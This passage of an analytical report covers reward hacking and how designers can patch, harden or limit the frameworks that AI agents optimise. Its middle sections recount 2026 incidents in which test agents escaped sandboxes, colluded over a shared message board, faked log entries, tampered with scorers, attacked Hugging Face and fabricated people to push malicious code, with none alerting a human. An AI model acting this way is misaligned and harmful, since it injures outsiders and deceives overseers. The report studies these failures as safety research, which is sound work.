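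*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer than most studies to separating the effects of training pressure and capability, because it runs two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. Zhao and colleagues cite it as finding that the exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning affects exploitation. But reinforcement learning also tends to improve reasoning, so we can't tell from two models how much of the rise came from a stronger habit of chasing rewards and how much from greater skill.

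Researchers could measure a model's skill at finding flaws separately from its inclination to exploit them. They could plant flaws of known difficulty, then ask the model to look for them in some runs and to do the task in others. They could also ask the model what the designer intended, and run the same task with the flaw removed to learn whether the model can do it honestly. If a model can find the flaw, describe the intended outcome and do the task honestly, but still exploits the flaw, then neither misunderstanding nor lack of ability explains the exploitation.

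Planted flaws would also make the count of exploits less dependent on noticing the model's misbehaviour. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. Researchers who know where each flaw is can record every use of it in a log that the model cannot edit.

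## What have AI agents done when a test environment had a gap?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real companies or people during cybersecurity tests. Each time, the designers had made a wrong assumption about the environment or how agents would use it. In the largest case, at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

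### What OpenAI relied on

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a software vulnerability that the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct access to the internet. Because they sometimes needed to install software, they had access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that they all shared.

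OpenAI used Artifactory partly as a safety measure, so that the agents did not have to contact public package sites themselves. But Artifactory could reach the internet, and it did not keep its users' activity separate. An agent that could manipulate Artifactory was therefore not isolated from the internet or from other agents.

OpenAI also did not intend to set impossible tasks, but its version of the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task can raise its score only through an error in the framework, so a persistent search for a high score leads it to such errors.

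### Two months of warnings

The first incidents came from ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open some linked files and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. This was an exploit, because the agents used credentials that OpenAI had given them and did not need a security flaw. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, which was a breach. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

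A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the flaws it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July.

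Agents were communicating again by a different method within about 20 hours. This timing comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code there. Over 90% of 533 agents already using the board joined the attack.

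The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

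### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting the flags would have earned them a perfect score. But under their instructions, they would fail if they used any method except the named vulnerability. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and so expected a scorer to check their logs, although OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

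The agents therefore spent days trying to make a false solution look genuine. Some worked on altering their logs, some on replacing the software they were meant to attack, and some on tampering with the scorer. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects and seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked.

That conclusion rests partly on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI system classified this reasoning and found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions, as Fortune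 (2026) had reported in July, but on both accounts the agents were trying to get a passing score.

The agents expected a check, which deterred them from the simplest exploit, as the theory of penalties predicts. But they could still search for ways to avoid detection, and that search led them to another company's servers. If they had expected no check, many would probably have submitted the calculated flags and stopped, which would have ruined the test results but harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

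Agents could alter some of what the logs recorded. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR reviewed contained commands or results that agents had faked. METR noticed only small, obvious trials and cannot rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received.

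### How agents gain from pooling what they find

Suppose an intrusion takes two discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. A lone agent makes both one time in a million, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.12%. If the agents share what they find, the group needs to make each discovery only once. The chance of that is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰

or about 70%, which makes the chance of both about 49%. Sharing has made success about 400 times as likely, and all 1,200 agents can then use the result. Copies of one model probably make similar discoveries, so the real advantage may be smaller. Still, the attack on Hugging Face did combine steps by different agents, and most of those who joined had discovered none of them.

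Some agents also took risks for the group. To help the group learn how the scorer worked, agents had to submit their answers and have a program send back information after their runs ended. Other experiments could crash the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinating agents recruited volunteers who had little time left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One volunteer reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

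This is an extreme form of the problem of penalties that run out, because further penalties can't deter an agent that already expects to fail. A framework designed around each agent's own score would also miss the agent's willingness to help the others, which supports Törnberg's argument for rules that govern whole populations of agents.

METR found that the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

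### The limits are software too

In Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations, the model had no access to the program that enforced the patches, whereas OpenAI's agents could act on the enforcement itself. The sandbox, the software store and the logs were all programs, and agents found flaws in each. Adding a control can therefore add a design error. Once an agent gets out of the sandbox, an estimate of the uniform error inside it no longer applies.

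Training had probably strengthened the habit of looking for such flaws. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs, much as cheating did in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle.

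### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have been able to reach the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

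That is about one run in 23,500. The rate may be higher among runs where the internet was actually available, since the total includes every run in which a model might have had access.

Anthropic's models had to find a hidden piece of data in what the company told them was a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment connected to the internet. The models reached real systems without needing to break out of the environment, and treated those systems as part of the exercise.

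### AISI's 122 runs

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
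| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are a weak basis for comparing models, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. It also left instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

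AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet only for their task, and that models with safety training did not need an explicit ban on deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that no legitimate solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the misbehaviour.

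### Exploit or breach?

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that failed | Sandboxes without direct internet access were isolated | The test had no internet access | Agents would use the internet only for their task |
| Did agents break out of the test? | Yes | No, the connection was open | No, AISI had allowed access |
| Effect on outsiders | Intrusion into Hugging Face and use of other parties' accounts | Access to three organisations' systems | Attempted attacks, no harm found |

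The same action can exploit a gap in one set of limits and break through another. Anthropic's models used a connection that the test had left open to break into the organisations' systems. AISI's agents stayed within AISI's technical limits while trying to get past somebody else's. Whether an agent broke out of its test is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do, but it helps to locate the error. OpenAI had to repair limits that had failed, whereas AISI had to add missing ones.

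### Would the same happen in ordinary use?

All three organisations had switched off some of their models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic notes that its models still had their safety training. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual product software and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found the credentials that started the attack.

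The tests also required hacking skills. Attacking the surrounding software is a smaller step for an agent whose task is to break into software than for one that answers complaints. But the spreadsheet task on 8 May did not involve hacking, and the agent still tried to get past its limits when it could not do the work.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. None of this gives a rate for ordinary use, because a list of incidents doesn't show how many runs passed without one.

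### Why intent is hard to infer

Anthropic's models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and AISI is not certain when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR had far more evidence, including the agents' written reasoning, but so much that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Sol was one of the models under investigation, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

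Experiments that vary the environment can avoid some of this guesswork. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how 12 features of the environment affected unsanctioned behaviour by 23 models in 11 test settings. Six features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent weighing up how to reach a goal, and six were not. The two groups contributed about equally, so calculated pursuit of a goal probably explains only part of such behaviour. A designer who changes only what an agent stands to gain or lose may not affect the rest.

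## Can a design be repaired or hardened faster than it is exploited?

Designers can stay ahead of exploitation by patching if a framework has few exploits, they notice losses while they can still reverse them, and they repair flaws faster than agents find new ones. OpenAI did not meet the last condition in July 2026, when its agents found a new way to communicate less than a day after it repaired its software store and resumed testing. Designers can also harden a framework in advance, so that its safety depends less on finding each flaw in time.

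### Blocking one exploit leaves the next

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why a single patch often achieves little. If an agent ranks one action highest and the designers penalise it, the next-best action is often a very similar one that just escapes the penalty. In the essay's example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and each patch they add works only until the AI can think of an option that the patch does not cover. As the AI becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it plans to invent a new one. When they stop it from administering drugs at all, it considers paying people to administer them.

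Something similar could happen at the complaints desk. Suppose honest work earns the agent 100 points a day, and five exploits earn more:

| Exploit | Points a day | Daily cost to the retailer and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket for each sentence of a complaint | 160 | £20 |
| Ask customers to send each sentence separately, and open a ticket for each message | 155 | £60 |
| Ask customers to wait ten days for news | 140 | £400 |
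| Refund everyone, whether or not they have a case | 120 | £900 |
| Close hard complaints as duplicates of easy ones | 105 | £150 |

The retailer bans the first exploit. The agent switches to the second, a nearly identical trick, and loses only 5 of its 60 extra points. After two more patches, the agent is refunding everyone, and the daily cost has risen from £20 to £900. Honest work becomes its best option only after the fifth patch. Each patch lowers the agent's score but can increase the harm, because the agent ranks exploits by points, not harm.

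In a reply to the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that a system that maximises a goal minus a list of penalties looks "totally doomed". He concludes that developers should build systems that do not maximise an explicit goal, and expects that reasonable people mostly will. Yudkowsky suspects that those systems would still pick the top-scoring option from a large set. Christiano's solution also requires changing the system itself. Designers who rely only on the framework cannot use it, because they have to allow for a system that maximises something they did not choose.

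### When patching works

Patching works best when designers can list every option. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square has no loophole, because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is a close substitute. Designers can also avoid endless patches if they can define success exactly. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a programmer can state precisely what counts as checkmate. Rule systems for people vary in how many exploits they contain. In the hundred-round runs by Liu and colleagues, the model found 12 loopholes in one rule system and 65 in another.

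The losses must also be visible and reversible. The retailer would soon notice a jump in refunds and could stop it after losing a few thousand pounds. It might not notice for months that the agent was closing hard complaints as duplicates. If one of those complaints was about a dangerous heater, a later patch could not undo any injury the heater had caused.

Speed matters too. Suppose the designers take r days to notice and repair an exploit, and the agent then takes s days to find another. The share of the time during which the agent has a working exploit is

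r / (r + s)

If an agent takes nine weeks to find a flaw and repair takes one, the design is exploitable 10% of the time. If the agent searches ten times as fast, this share rises to 53%, and at a hundred times the speed it is 92%. The regular proxy updates that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose must also keep pace with the agent's search.

A patch closes one gap between the proxy and the true value. It reduces the uniform error only if that gap was the largest, and a stronger agent may reach larger gaps that nobody has seen yet.

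### Searching for loopholes before adoption

Designers can attack a framework themselves before anyone relies on it. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, tried this with a scheme called the Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich, which multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. In their version, an Irish company with its management in Bermuda licenses patents to a Dutch company, which licenses them to the companies that sell the product. Fratrič and colleagues tested whether a program could find this scheme by searching through what the laws allow:

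1. They translated a selection of laws, including American, Dutch and European Union ones, into logical rules that a program can apply. Each rule carries a label with its legal source.
2. The program starts with an American company that owns a patent. At each step it can create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it.
3. A company with the right to use the patent earns a fixed revenue in the country where it operates, from $30 million in Ireland to $700 million in the United States. A company that licenses out the patent can charge 90% of the other company's revenue.
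4. The program calculates the group's profit after tax and set-up costs. It explores widely at first, then concentrates more on profitable structures.

Fratrič and colleagues then compared only structures that earned revenue in all four countries they modelled. These structures do the same business, so without loopholes they should keep about the same profit. But their profits fell into groups with sharp drops between them. The most profitable group applied each of two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times per structure, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups.

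A second program looked for a rule to separate high-profit structures, which Fratrič and colleagues treated as tax avoidance, from the rest. The rule it found describes the core of the Double Irish scheme, but it would make an imperfect patch. About one in six of the structures it flagged was compliant. The paper says the rule caught 99% of avoidance schemes and left 67% of compliant structures alone, but these figures appear to be swapped, because they fit the paper's other results only if reversed. If so, the rule missed a third of the schemes.

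The program also rediscovered a scheme the researchers already knew about when given a small set of laws that included the relevant ones. Extending the method to a whole tax code would be much harder. Fratrič and colleagues say translating laws into formal rules is the main obstacle, because even large language models did it poorly. They also warn that their results depend on one interpretation of the law, and recommend restricting only the most severe schemes.

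Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, avoided the translation by giving language models the legal texts themselves. They assembled 36 known American tax strategies, each of which took experts at least nine hours to write out and verify. They then changed one step in each so that the strategy clearly failed. OpenAI's o3 still judged 12 of the 36 altered strategies viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 judged 14 viable, and Anthropic's Claude 4 judged 20 viable. No model could consistently invent workable strategies, although o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, produced one that appears to be new and workable.

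*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found a similar weakness in GPT-4o, which struggled to detect an inconsistency in US tax law without an expert's guidance. All of these models are more than a year old. Current ones may do better, which would help tax advisers as well as tax officials.

False alarms make this kind of testing labour-intensive. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, about 13% of the distinct exploits that the trained model found in real regulations matched no known amendment. Each of these could be a new loophole or a mistake, and a regulator would need experts to tell which.

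Testing can lower the uniform error over the options the testers search, but it reveals little about other options. Even a good search will probably miss something if there are many flaws. If a framework has 20 exploits and the testers independently have a 90% chance of finding each one, they will find all 20 only about 12% of the time, and an agent needs only one that they missed. A stronger optimiser can therefore undo the benefit of testing, unless the designers keep testing with a search at least as strong.

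### Leaving the decision to a judge

A rule such as "one ticket per order" settles in advance what an agent may do, while a standard such as "treat customers fairly" leaves someone to decide afterwards whether the agent complied. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to create, but standards usually cost more to use because people have to interpret them before they act and judges have to interpret them afterwards.

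Suppose a rule costs £10,000 to write and 1p to apply to each decision, while a standard costs £1,000 to write and £1 to apply. The rule is cheaper once it covers more than about 9,100 decisions. An AI agent that makes millions of decisions therefore needs rules for its routine work. A standard is more useful for cases that are too rare or too hard to foresee to justify writing a rule.

Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between rules and standards, since both can be simple or complex. Adding 50 exceptions to a rule does not turn it into a standard, and the rule still does not cover exploits that the exceptions don't address.

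Tax law uses both rules and standards. Many countries add a general anti-avoidance rule, which is a standard despite its name, to their detailed tax codes. It typically lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that follows the letter of the law but exists mainly to avoid tax. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had similar power over JPMorgan's bids under its general ban on manipulation.

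Such a standard deters little if breaking it carries no penalty. Blair-Stanek and colleagues explain that in the United States, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy may escape penalties if it has a "reasonable basis", even if it would fail in court. Suppose a strategy saves $100 in tax, and there is a 10% chance that the taxpayer must repay the $100 without a penalty. The strategy is then worth $90 on average, before fees and interest.

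A competent judge can greatly lower the uniform error, because a standard also covers actions that nobody listed. But an agent can then look for the judge's mistakes instead of loopholes. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of abusive plans and the agent can predict which ones, the agent has about an even chance of finding, among 14 abusive plans, one that the judge will accept. A stronger optimiser may be better at predicting the judge or persuading it. Persuasion can be easy, as with the revised prompt Wahi describes, which won over an AI judge by adopting its preferred vocabulary.

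The judge also has to be independent. If the retailer's supervisor earned a bonus for closed tickets, it would have a reason to approve ticket splitting. An AI judge built from the same model as the agent might miss the same things or be biased in the agent's favour.

Under a standard, even a perfect judge decides only after the act, so the standard cannot prevent irreversible harm unless the agent expects the judgment and cares about it. Kaplow argues that when people can easily work out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later. An honest agent that cannot tell what a judge will accept may also avoid useful actions that the judge would have allowed.

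### Paying a fixed share of the result

An employer seldom knows everything a worker could do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) asks which contract best protects an employer who knows only some of the worker's possible actions and judges each contract by its worst possible result. He proves that no contract guarantees the employer more than the best linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of output.

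Suppose the share is one third, and the employer knows that the worker can produce output worth 1,500 on average at a personal cost of 100. This action pays him 500, so he gains 400 after costs. He may have other options that she has never heard of, but he will choose one only if he gains at least 400 from it. His pay must then be at least 400. Because the employer keeps twice what she pays him, she gets at least 800. In general, if α is the worker's share and V is the most he can gain from the known actions,

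employer's profit ≥ V × (1 − α) / α

Other contracts can leave her much worse off. Suppose she pays a bonus of 500 if output reaches 600, and nothing otherwise. If the known action always reaches that target, the worker again gains 400 from it. But he might discover an effortless way to produce exactly 600, which would earn him 500 and leave her with 100.

Carroll also calculates the best share, which is the square root of the known action's cost divided by its output. Here that is √(100/1,500), or about 26%, and it raises the guarantee from 800 to about 825.

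To prove that no other contract does better, Carroll takes an arbitrary contract and finds the employer's worst case. He then draws a straight line that passes through that point and never falls below the contract. A contract that follows the line pays the worker at least as much for any output, and it gives the employer at least as good a guarantee. If the line includes a fixed payment, the employer can do better by removing it, because the payment does not affect which action the worker chooses.

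The proof has several assumptions:

- The employer observes the true output.
- Both sides care only about average results.
- The worker's pay can never fall below zero.
- At least one known action produces more than it costs.

The worker must also not gain too much from bad actions outside the contract. Carroll says the model does not suit cases where the worker might steal all the output. In the example with a one-third share, if an unknown action gave the worker a private benefit of 100, he would need only 300 in pay to choose it, and the employer's guarantee would fall to 600. With a private benefit of 400, the guarantee would be zero.

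The retailer could apply the same idea by rewarding the complaints agent in proportion to the value of the problems it fixes, instead of paying a bonus for reaching a target. It would still need to measure that value, because a contract that pays a share of the points for closed tickets guarantees only closed tickets.

A linear contract limits the damage from unknown actions when the proxy is already accurate, but it does not reduce the proxy's average or uniform error. As long as the assumptions hold, a stronger agent cannot undo the contract's guarantee, because extra options can only raise the agent's gain, and the employer's minimum profit rises with it. However, a stronger agent may find a way to falsify the proxy or to gain from something the contract does not cover.

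If the employer knew all of the worker's options, she could usually do better with a contract designed for them than with one that provides this guarantee. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, identify conditions under which a linear contract is still best when the other party has its own internal organisation. This could matter if, for example, a retailer pays a company that runs many AI agents instead of rewarding each agent.

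### Limiting stakes, speed and actions

Designers can also accept that some errors will remain and limit how much each one can cost. The most that the retailer can lose through refunds is

largest refund × refunds per day × days until someone stops them

Refund limits and regular checks cap the retailer's loss even if nobody foresees the exploit. If the agent can issue 200 refunds a day of up to £50 each, and someone checks the accounts once a week, the retailer can lose at most £70,000 before the check. With a limit of £20, 100 refunds a day and a daily check, it can lose at most £2,000.

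The cases from human institutions give only indirect support for limits on speed. The grid operator had time to respond to JPMorgan's bids, whereas the attack on Balancer was too fast for anyone to stop. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much loss a speed limit alone would have prevented.

Limits on stakes and speed reduce the damage an agent can do, but it can still choose the wrong action as often as before. The limits also have to cover the total across all actions and all copies of the agent. An agent limited to £50 per refund can pay out £500 in ten refunds, and 1,000 copies that each stay within a daily limit of £2,000 can together lose £2 million a day. Limits on money also don't prevent harm that involves no payment, such as telling a customer that a dangerous heater is safe.

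Limits on actions can lower the uniform error by removing some of the options the system can reach. Arbital recommends that an AI choose only from approved kinds of strategy, rather than from everything that hasn't been banned. This should help with the nearest unblocked strategy, since people won't have approved an exploit they haven't thought of. If the complaints agent may send only ten approved replies, people can check all ten. But a conversation with five replies already allows 100,000 sequences, and replies that are harmless on their own may do harm together. For example, it is reasonable to ask a customer to wait two days, but asking five times in a row recreates the ten-day exploit.

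A limit that holds will restrain even a stronger optimiser, but a tight limit also gives the optimiser more reason to try to break it, as OpenAI's agents did. Limits therefore work best when a separate system enforces them. For example, the retailer's bank could refuse payments above the daily limit, whatever the complaints software requested.

Every limit also prevents some useful work. If one customer in 20 is owed more than £20, a person has to handle those cases. An agent with ten approved replies cannot solve an unusual problem, even if it knows how. The retailer will be tempted to relax the limits when the agent has worked well for a while, although a good record on ordinary complaints provides little evidence about the uniform error.

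Limits can also give patching time to work. If the retailer can lose at most £2,000 a day and takes a week to repair each exploit, no exploit costs it more than £14,000 in refunds. The agent might find another exploit the same day, but if its legitimate work saves the retailer more than £2,000 a day, the retailer can afford to keep patching.

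## Does limiting how hard a system optimises make a rough design good enough?

Designers can also leave a framework's errors in place and limit how hard the system searches. When one option in 10,000 was flawed, searching 250 options under the same framework gave good results, while searching 10,000 gave terrible ones. A rough design can therefore be good enough if the system stops searching in time. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the search, but each requires the designer to know something in advance, such as what safe behaviour looks like or how wrong the proxy can be.

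### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each. At the complaints desk, it could be everything that experienced clerks have done with similar complaints. With q at 1%, the agent would choose at random from the 1% of those actions expected to earn the most points.

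Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of q, and the quantilizer scales this up to 1 by dividing by q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

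Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If h(a) is the harm from each action, and harm is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%. This holds even if the most harmful actions have the highest scores. MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

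In the example with one flawed option in 10,000, the flawed options always rank at the top, so the bound is exact:

| Fraction sampled from (q) | Chance of choosing a flawed option | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

Full maximisation also gives −10. Best-of-n sampling with few candidates is close to a quantilizer. An option has to appear among the n candidates to win, so it is at most n times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. With 100 candidates, the expected true value was 2.4, nearly the same as with q at 1%.

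With a quantilizer, designers can use the average error again. In the example that error was 0.002, and dividing it by a q of 1% gives 0.2, the gap between proxy score and true value in the third row. But the designers have to know the share of flawed options to a precision much finer than q. If they set q at 1% and want at most one choice in ten to be flawed, the flawed share of the base distribution can be at most 0.1%. To be 95% confident of that, they would have to check about 3,000 options and find no flaws.

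They also have to measure harm separately from hidden benefits. Suppose 1% of the clerks' actions do hidden harm worth 100, and another 1% do hidden good worth 100. The two cancel out, so the clerks' average looks harmless. But if the harmful actions score highest, a quantilizer with q at 1% chooses only those and does 100 worth of harm every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, and the designer knows only their average, exact imitation of the base distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

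Carey also tested quantilizers on three small control tasks with flawed rewards, using recordings of people as the base distribution. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system that maximised those points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximisers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q at 1% also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. A shortage of examples may partly explain the worse results, since 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four.

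### Stopping before true reward falls

A developer can limit how hard a reinforcement learning system optimises by ending its training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to work out when to stop.

A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If each occupancy measure is a point in space, the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

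Suppose training starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy. True reward also rises if its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the path reaches a face, it cannot leave the solid, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, true reward falls. As training continues, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so each unit of distance raises the proxy less and is more likely to lower true reward.

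The stopping rule is therefore to end training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain, where θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the gain drops below half the steepest possible. At 0.4 times the steepest possible gain, for example, the path is about 66° from the proxy, so it could be 96° from the true reward, and continuing along it could lower the true reward.

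Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, and the rule prevented the fall every time. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule ends training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of the possible true rewards would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the designer's θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

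### Penalising unfamiliar situations

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan let training continue but penalise the system for reaching situations that the base policy seldom visits. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each situation, so it can miss large changes in where those actions lead. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

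Their penalty uses a different measure, chi-squared (χ²) divergence, to compare the two policies' occupancy measures. If a policy makes a situation k times as common, KL divergence weights that situation by log k, while χ² weights it by roughly k. In the heavy-tailed example, raising a one-in-a-trillion outcome to one in 1,000 gave a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, but the χ² divergence is about a million.

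If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations. With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, true reward improves by at least 0.375. The proof covers only policies that stay within situations and actions that the base policy sometimes produces.

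The table shows the true reward in five experiments, and higher is better. In the tomato task, a robot can earn undeserved reward by standing in a sprinkler, because every plant looks watered from there.

| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
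| Blood-sugar control (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty did worse than the base policy every time, and almost any penalty prevented most of the damage. The χ² penalty did best in all five rows, but its lead on the language model was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same for a language model that gives a single answer, because it does not move through a series of situations. The results make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. A designer who cannot measure true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

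Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee too weak. They train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which gives the bound

gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

For the policy in the example, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.375 to about 0.46. The reported worst-case results are also better than the earlier method's in all five test environments. The new method still needs an estimate of r, and it offers no reassurance about situations the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

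### Tests on language models

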